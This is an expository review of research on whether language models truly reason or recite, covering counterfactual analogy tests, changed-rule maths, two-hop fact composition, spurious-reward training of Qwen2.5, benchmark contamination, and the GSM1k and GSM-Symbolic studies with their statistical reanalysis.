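Among tasks with changed rules, researchers have argued most about letter-string analogies. In a typical puzzle, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average score of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West then gave GPT-3 the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and it did poorly.

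Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They made new alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen letters, with seven alphabets for each number, and made two more from symbols. Each prompt showed the alphabet in full. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75.3% accuracy, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the normal one, but the models' accuracy fell when letters were reordered and fell sharply again when symbols replaced them.

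In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the obstacle was counting. They used a shuffled alphabet in which the sixth to tenth letters are b f z t n and the last six are p d i c s e. If b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c should become p d i s, because n follows t and s follows c. They argue that a solver must convert the letters into positions, which requires accurate counting, a known weakness of language models. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of such puzzles, but when it could write and run code, it did about as well as people. Although the prompt did not tell it to, it wrote programs that numbered the letters, so that 6 7 8 9 became 6 7 8 10 and 21 22 23 24 became 21 22 23 25. When the researchers told the same version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.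 Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code helped only a little.

This experiment was fairly small. In an earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) say they gave the code-running model 120 puzzles, all based on one shuffled alphabet. When it declined to answer, they asked again until it answered.

In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver needs to know only that s comes after c, not that c is the 24th letter. In their comprehension checks, GPT-4 named the next letter almost without error and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. They also point out that code helped less with puzzles about sorting or repairing a sequence, and that Webb and colleagues had not tried using code on the symbol alphabets.

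The two sides' evidence partly concerns different steps of the puzzle. The solver first has to notice that n comes right after t in the shuffled alphabet, and then find the letter that comes right after c. Lewis and Mitchell's check covers the second step. Webb and colleagues tested the first by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 could usually apply the relation once it was named, but it rarely recognized the relation on its own. Webb and colleagues treat this as a counting problem, separate from analogy, which seems too generous because recognizing the relation is a large part of solving the puzzle. Still, GPT-4 wrote suitable programs without being told how, which would be hard to explain if it had merely memorized puzzles in the ordinary alphabet.

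GPT-4 reached the human level on these puzzles only because it could run code. Without code it scored 21.7%, so a newer model's score is a fair comparison only if that model couldn't run code either.

### Newer models

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replace the mathematical rule behind each problem with an invented one, which the new problem stated. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the invented rule. One rule puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20 instead of 14. In the example they describe, the model being tested ignored the new order and used the usual one.

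They tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which they had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Ordinary problems | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 36.0% |

Faulty questions probably explain only a little of the drop. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the changed problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. But the changed problems came from only part of the ordinary set and may have been harder for other reasons. Chen and colleagues interpret the failures as recitation, but one example cannot show that recitation caused most of them. They also do not compare the models before and after reinforcement learning on the changed problems, so the result does not show that this training made the models less flexible.

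Vashishtha and colleagues tested stronger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and found a difficulty that changed-rule tests miss. Tests like those of Wu and colleagues state the new rule, so the model only has to calculate forwards. In causal reasoning, a counterfactual question also requires inferring something hidden. One of their programs uses a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. For any input above 15, it returns the input plus r if r is below 5, and the input times r otherwise. Suppose an input of 16 gave 19, and the model is asked what 20 would have given. It has to infer that r is 3 before it can reach the answer, 23. The models did well when they were told r, but their accuracy fell by 25% to 40% when they had to infer it.

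Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on matched versions of a task, one with the usual rules and one with changed rules. These models can very probably add two-digit numbers in base 9, particularly if they can run code. But base 9 is now a well-known test, so success on it would be little evidence of how they handle rules that are new to them.

### Whether changed rules are simply harder

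Wu and colleagues accept that a score might be lower under a changed rule just because the new task is harder. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than sums in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol. In their melody task, a musician might recall a note in the familiar key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

People also do better with familiar material. They reason more reliably when a problem's content fits the correct conclusion. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, find a similar pattern in language models. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could adapt to the changed rules given enough time, but they did not test this. Lewis and Mitchell did test people, but they compared accuracy, so someone who took three times as long with a shuffled alphabet and still answered correctly would show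 no decline.

However, familiarity explains GPT-4's scores across number bases better than difficulty does. GPT-4 did much better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 needs six digits beyond the usual ten and base 11 needs only one.

Testing people on the same puzzles helps show which changes make a task harder for people as well as models. In Lewis and Mitchell's longer study, some puzzles added a complication, such as reversing the order of the letters. People averaged only 36% on puzzles with one complication, and GPT-4 averaged 27%. People did especially badly when these puzzles also used symbols. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people also did worse when the puzzle skipped a letter instead of moving to the next one. A model's failure on such puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it was reciting.

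On the simplest puzzles, though, people had little trouble with the new alphabets. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) compared 42 children aged 7 to 9 and 62 adults with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The children and adults easily applied their skill at solving analogies to Greek letters and symbols, but the models did not.

Lewis and Mitchell found an even clearer difference with digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with one entry to fill in. The missing entry was always at the bottom right in the original puzzles. They moved it to random positions in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

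| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the gap did not make the puzzles harder for people, but it lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points. GPT-4 is unlikely to have misunderstood the task, because it correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a sample grid. It also coped with unfamiliar symbols, so it had not simply memorized strings of digits. It may have learned to continue a pattern from beginning to end, which is how it produces all its text. That would help much less when the gap was in the middle.

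## Multi-step calculation and the Qwen2.5 results

A model may get each step of a task right on its own and still fail when it has to take several steps in a row. Researchers look for this failure with compositional tests, in which they ask the model about each step separately and then about the whole chain. For example, a model that knows Hamlet's country is Denmark and Denmark's capital is Copenhagen should be able to name the capital of Hamlet's country.

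Press and colleagues described this failure in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found it again in newer models. It defines the gap as the share of examples for which a model answers both single steps correctly but gets the combined question wrong. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered 119 of 120 single-step questions correctly, but only 35 of 60 combined ones. They typically gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital.

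### Two facts learned separately

A correct answer about real facts does not prove that a model combined them. A model that correctly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have read about Yoko Ono and the song in the same article. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore used invented people in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), on 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, while for the other 243 it included only the separate facts.

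All four models learned the single facts. They also did well on the 243 unseen combined questions when they could first write down whom Russ had married, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible reason is the order in which a model looks up facts. A transformer processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed.

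*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to the form in which fine-tuning stores a fact. Fine-tuning stores "Hay" as an answer to output, but the second step needs "Hay" as a person to look up. When the researchers stored new facts in the form that the second step uses, the model combined them more often than facts it had already learned. Wang and Sun suspected a similar split between reading and writing a name in their study of reversed facts.

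The models' complete failure in Balesni and colleagues' main experiment is therefore partly due to its design. The models could combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and they could combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often say who had created Kevin's favourite language.

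Other small models do poorly even without fine-tuning on invented facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models a prompt with three people's birth years, followed by three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these other people, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

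None of these tests covers a leading 2026 model. In tests with real facts, Balesni and colleagues found that the gap between answering immediately and answering after written reasoning might be shrinking as models grow, though larger models may also have memorized more of the combined answers.

### Long multiplication

Arithmetic problems can involve longer chains of steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer.

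To test whether the models only lacked practice, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions gave the same result, as did training far past the point where scores on the practised sizes stopped improving. This longer training cost $50,000 for the version without worked solutions.

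Some of the models' partial successes came from shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn that 347 × 268 ends in 6 without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues found that models did learn such patterns, so partial credit can make a model look as if it is following the procedure.

A newer model that can run code avoids the problem because the program does the multiplication. As with the letter-string puzzles, a fair comparison with the older models' scores has to exclude code.

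### Why the number of steps should vary

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ.

| Steps | 98% accuracy per step | 99.8% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |

The second model leads by less than 2 points on single steps and by 29 points on a test with 20 steps. The larger lead may seem to show a new ability, but both leads arise because the second model makes a tenth as many mistakes per step. Neither model has learned a different method. The second model seems to have almost closed the gap at 20 steps, but the gap reopens at 100.

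A program that generates questions can vary their length, and plotting accuracy against length helps to separate the possible explanations. If a model has become more reliable at each step, its accuracy should rise at every length and still decline smoothly as questions get longer. Memorizing published 20-step questions would raise its score only on those questions. Training on short problems can produce almost perfect scores up to the longest length used in training and failure beyond it, as it did for GPT-3.

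Measured accuracy need not follow the formula. The number of steps in long multiplication grows roughly with the product of the two numbers' lengths, so multiplying two five-digit numbers takes about 25/9, or 2.8, times as many steps as multiplying two three-digit numbers. If GPT-4's mistakes had been independent and equally likely at every step, its accuracy would have fallen from 59% to about 23%. It fell to almost zero, so longer problems must also have made the individual steps harder or led the model to abandon the procedure. A model that checks its work could do better than the formula predicts.

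### Random rewards on a familiar test

The most disputed results about multi-step calculation concern Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They replaced the usual reward, given for correct answers, with progressively worse rewards.

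| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4% |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, yet they produced almost three quarters of the normal gain. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the same rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse.

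Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team that tested base 9) ran the untrained model with and without the chat template, the standard text that formats each question as a conversation. The model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. Training may therefore have taught the model to cope with an unfamiliar format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several such papers, arguing that a claim of better reasoning should at least require a higher score than careful prompting alone achieves.

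This leaves open why the untrained model could score 72.2% in the first place.

### Finishing someone else's question

Wu and colleagues suspected that the test was in the model's pretraining data, so they gave the model the first part of each problem and let it continue. One prompt ended after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model of the same size, completed the question word for word (it is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 generated a different question.

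The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 is particularly informative because the two have the same form, but AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5 was released. If the model were merely good at guessing how competition questions end, it should have guessed some of the 2025 ones too.

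The researchers also counted how often the model's continuation contained the correct answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct answer to 53.6% of problems when it saw the first 60% of the question, and to 41.2% when it saw the first 40%. On AIME 2024, it answered four of the 30 problems correctly whether it saw the whole question or only the first 40%.

Llama's corresponding figure on MATH-500 was 2.4%, but this comparison is of limited use because the model answered only 1.6% of the problems correctly even when it saw them in full. A version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 43.6% on full problems and 15.0% from the first 60%, so some answers may be guessable from an incomplete question. The exact completions are better evidence of contamination.

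However, a low completion rate does not show that a model never trained on the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the later model Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of them, while Qwen3-14B, the finished assistant, completed only 7.4%. Further training can apparently make a model less likely to recite a problem without removing the problem's influence, so the method works best on models that have had only pretraining.

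These results show that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the published problems, but not how much of the gain under random rewards came from memory.

### Problems made after the model

To test that, Wu and colleagues needed problems that the model could not have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build a problem with a given number of steps, it takes two shorter expressions and joins them with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It produced 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. This is one of their five-step examples:

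45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

With the chat template, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell gradually as the problems got longer. Without it, accuracy was highest at three steps and then declined, so a test of only single-step problems would have underestimated what the models could do.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for testing.

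| Reward | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
| Random | Small, unstable gains at best | Those gains gradually disappeared |
| Inverted (highest for wrong answers) | Rapid collapse | Rapid collapse |

With correct rewards, Qwen eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Llama never did, so Qwen was better at this kind of calculation. Despite this strength, Qwen did not benefit from random rewards here as it had on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came mainly from contamination.

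The collapse under inverted rewards is consistent with the 24.1-point gain in the earlier table, because the two experiments used different rewards. Shao and colleagues rewarded one common wrong answer to each problem, often one close to the right answer. Inverted rewards give equal credit to every wrong answer, including nonsense. When Wu and colleagues rewarded common wrong answers on RandomCalculation, the results resembled those for random rewards.

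RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. It consists of bare arithmetic with long decimal answers, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so the researchers scored each answer *a* by its distance from the correct value *b*:

score = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

(A tiny constant in the last denominator avoids division by zero.) In the example above, a model could ignore the complicated middle term, add 45² and 81² to get 8586, and score more than 0.999. An answer of 8600 would still score about 0.5. A higher score therefore does not always mean the model carried out more steps correctly. The two experiments also used different reward schemes, since the one on MATH-500 gave either full reward or none.

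AIME offers a closer comparison between old and new problems. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the scores are noisy because each year has only 30 problems.

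### Ability that was already there

Shao and colleagues propose instead that training brings out a useful habit the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to more than 95%.

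Random rewards could strengthen a habit because of clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far an update can move each token's probability, usually to 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping doesn't restrict its increase. On average, random rewards should therefore make the model's most likely choices even more likely.

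Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it strengthens memorized answers. Shao and colleagues tested their own version of the mechanism by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". The model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1's score fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

This supports their view but does not rule out memorization. Wu and colleagues found valid Python code in Qwen's answers to incomplete problems, so the solutions in its training data may have contained code. Starting with Python could then help the model recall those solutions. Code also does not explain all of the improvement, because training on common wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score just as much when Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing code.

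Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. After training on misleading rewards, Qwen assigned higher probabilities to MATH-500's answers but lower ones to the text as a whole. The researchers could raise or lower its score on contaminated tests by changing the activity of particular neurons. But they had classified questions as leaked if the model answered them wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, a definition that would also include questions it had learned to solve by using code better.

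They also chose MinervaMath as one of their two main examples of contamination because misleading rewards changed scores on it so much. Yet Wu and colleagues' model could complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath's problems. The model's training data may have included those problems in other wordings, which an exact match would miss, or the gain may not have come from memorization.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

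Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the model often improved with clipping switched off, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen no consistent improvement without it. Chen and colleagues also used random rewards to raise a Llama model's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 training steps, although that run later collapsed. This Llama model had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a model that already answers most problems correctly.

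Their result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it is weak evidence against contamination. They report signs that both the original Llama and its teacher model were trained on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test, did not make similar gains, so contamination alone does not seem to be enough to produce them.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that random rewards can work without memorized questions. It tests OLMo 2 at successive points in the model's training, using newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. At the end of ordinary pretraining, correct rewards raised the model's score by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting score of 13.5%, shortly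 after the beginning of mid-training, a later stage with a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data.

The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight ended between 59% and 77.5%, and they account for most of the gain. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Random rewards can produce large gains on unseen problems, but not reliably.

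In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned mathematics from random tokens, so training must have made it better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

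That knowledge seems to have come from data that OLMo 2's developers chose partly to suit particular tasks, because large gains from random rewards appeared only after the model began training on those data. If they included many similar word problems, the model had practised the test task without seeing the questions. OLMo 2's training data are public, so researchers can check.

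## Rewritten grade-school maths problems

RandomCalculation's problems were new to the models, but they also looked nothing like the competition problems they replaced. A closer comparison changes the questions but keeps the same kind of problem. Researchers have often done this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. They require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week. He writes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 pages a week, or 624 a year.

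By June 2024, the best models scored above 95%. The test questions had then been online for more than two years, and developers were free to train on the benchmark's other 7,473 questions. A high score could therefore come partly from memory, or from practice on this kind of question.

### A new set of the same difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write the problems without help from language models.

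To match GSM8K's difficulty, the researchers estimated how many calculation steps each of its problems takes and asked writers for the same mix. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the required number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further review, 1,375 of the 2,108 drafts remained. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and larger numbers can make a problem harder for a model, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

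They then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from sets of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 from GSM1k. With so few people, this comparison could miss a modest difference in difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets, but these models are weak, so their results can only show that the easiest problems match. Some Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k, which suggests that its harder problems were not unusually hard either.

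The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

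Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test questions. For each question, they summed the log probabilities the model assigned to each token and divided by the number of characters. Models that gave the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

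Leaked questions probably explain part of the drops, but several models did not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22b gave the GSM8K text the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, gave the text a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. A version of Mistral trained with rewards for individual solution steps had one of the largest drops, although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rewards carried information about GSM8K's solutions. They add that developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

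The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers kept the test out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. High accuracy also limits how large a drop can be. If a model can solve 95% of new problems, memorizing the old ones can add at most 5 points, so a strong model could have trained on every GSM8K question and still show almost no drop.

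The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so models trained since then may have seen it.

### Turning questions into templates

People need a lot of time to write a matched set, and they must start again if it leaks. A program can produce new versions of a question in seconds if someone first marks the parts that may change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this for 100 GSM8K test questions. In one version, Valeria gets out 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 238 toys. The solver has to work out how many balls came in the tube.

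The table shows how a template for this question works. The last column is an invented example.

| | Template | Valeria's version | Another possible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | a name | Valeria | Amira |
| Blocks | *x* | 71 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | *y* | 47 | 5 |
| Rings | *z* | 30 | 8 |
| Total with the balls | *t* | 238 | 40 |
| Answer | *t* − (*x* + *y* + *z*) | 90 | 15 |

The story and the solution steps stay fixed. Each letter has a range of permitted values, and conditions rule out combinations of values that make no sense. Here *t* has to be larger than *x* + *y* + *z*, or the tube would contain a negative number of balls.

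The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each of 100 questions, making 50 parallel tests. They gave these to 25 models, with eight worked examples before every question. They also made harder templates with one or two extra conditions. For example, they added a further price cut after 25 minutes to a question about the price of a phone call, then a discount on large bills. A final set added a detail that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

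| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the 50 new scores. Changing only the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw signs of contamination in these results. They also hypothesized that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

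The extra conditions are weak evidence for this hypothesis because they usually make solutions longer, which creates more chances for error. Contamination matters mainly for the comparison between the original questions and the versions with new names and numbers, and the later dispute is about how much the results on those two sets differ.

### Why 50 versions are not 50 questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score. For Phi-3.5-mini, the original score was 88%, and the new scores averaged 82.1% with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The original score is therefore only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is high but not extraordinary for a single set of names and numbers. The test makes the gap seem much larger, at 12 standard errors, because it treats 88% as exact and counts only the uncertainty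 in the average of the new scores, which is about 0.5 points.

The 50 versions of a question also share most of what makes it easy or hard. If a model cannot handle a price that changes partway through a phone call, it will probably fail nearly all 50 versions of the phone question. Those 50 wrong answers reveal one weakness, and 50 more would give almost no information about how the model handles questions about toys or kiwis. A statistical test that treats all 5,000 answers as independent will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in its result.

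Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the 25 models and took this into account. All 20 have downloadable weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For 56 of the 100 questions, the largest model, Gemma 2 (27B), got the original and all 50 versions either all right or all wrong.

They analysed each model's answers with a mixed model, a statistical method for data that come in groups. In simplified form, it is:

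log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × (0 for an original, 1 for a new version) + *u*

The term *u* is a random effect with a separate value for each of the 100 questions. It is high for a question that the language model usually answers correctly in every version, and low for one it usually fails. The term *b* then measures the effect of being a new version. To see how uncertain *b* was, the researchers repeated the analysis 2,000 times on random selections of the questions, always keeping the versions of a question together.

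Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, all of them drops. At the usual 5% threshold, about one model in 20 would show a significant change by chance alone. After the researchers corrected for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

| Model | Original questions | New versions | Still significant after allowing for larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | Yes |
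| Mistral-7B-Instruct (v0.1) | 36.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Gemma (7B, instruction-tuned) | 31.0% | 22.8% | No |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 69.0% | 61.1% | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | No |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 55.0% | 47.4% | Yes |
| Gemma (2B) | 19.0% | 12.0% | No |
| Mathstral (7B) | 82.0% | 75.1% | Yes |

(The last column uses the results before the correction for 20 tests.)

The other 12 models may also be worse at the new versions. Two of them fell by about 7 points, narrowly missing statistical significance, and a test with only 100 questions can easily miss a real drop of that size. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions. This is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would score lower on the new ones.

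Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the largest drop for Gemma (7B), from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the repeat its score barely changed, from 48.0% to 47.7%. Długosz and colleagues think that differences from the original study probably arose because the developers had updated the models. A copying error seems more likely in this case, because the original results list exactly the same average and spread on the new questions for Gemma (7B) and its instruction-tuned version, and the same is true of four other pairs of models.

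In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues respond to a statistical critique by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver that really understands a question should also solve every version in which only the names differ, so its scores should hardly vary. This is a reasonable standard for reliability, since a model that solves 45 of 50 renamed versions is less dependable than a careful pupil. But its mistakes do not show that it had memorized the original or that it cannot reason.

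### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers. They compared the numbers in the original and new versions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the shares of numbers below the same cutoff in each set. The result was 0.12, so at some cutoff the share of smaller numbers was 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

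To allow for this, the researchers calculated each question's number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The load is about 7.4 for Valeria's question and 4.3 for the invented version in the earlier table, although both take the same steps. When the researchers added the load to the mixed model, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant.

In its answer to Valeria's question, Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 instead of 158 from 238, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is an arithmetic slip, but the second looks more like a failure to understand the situation.

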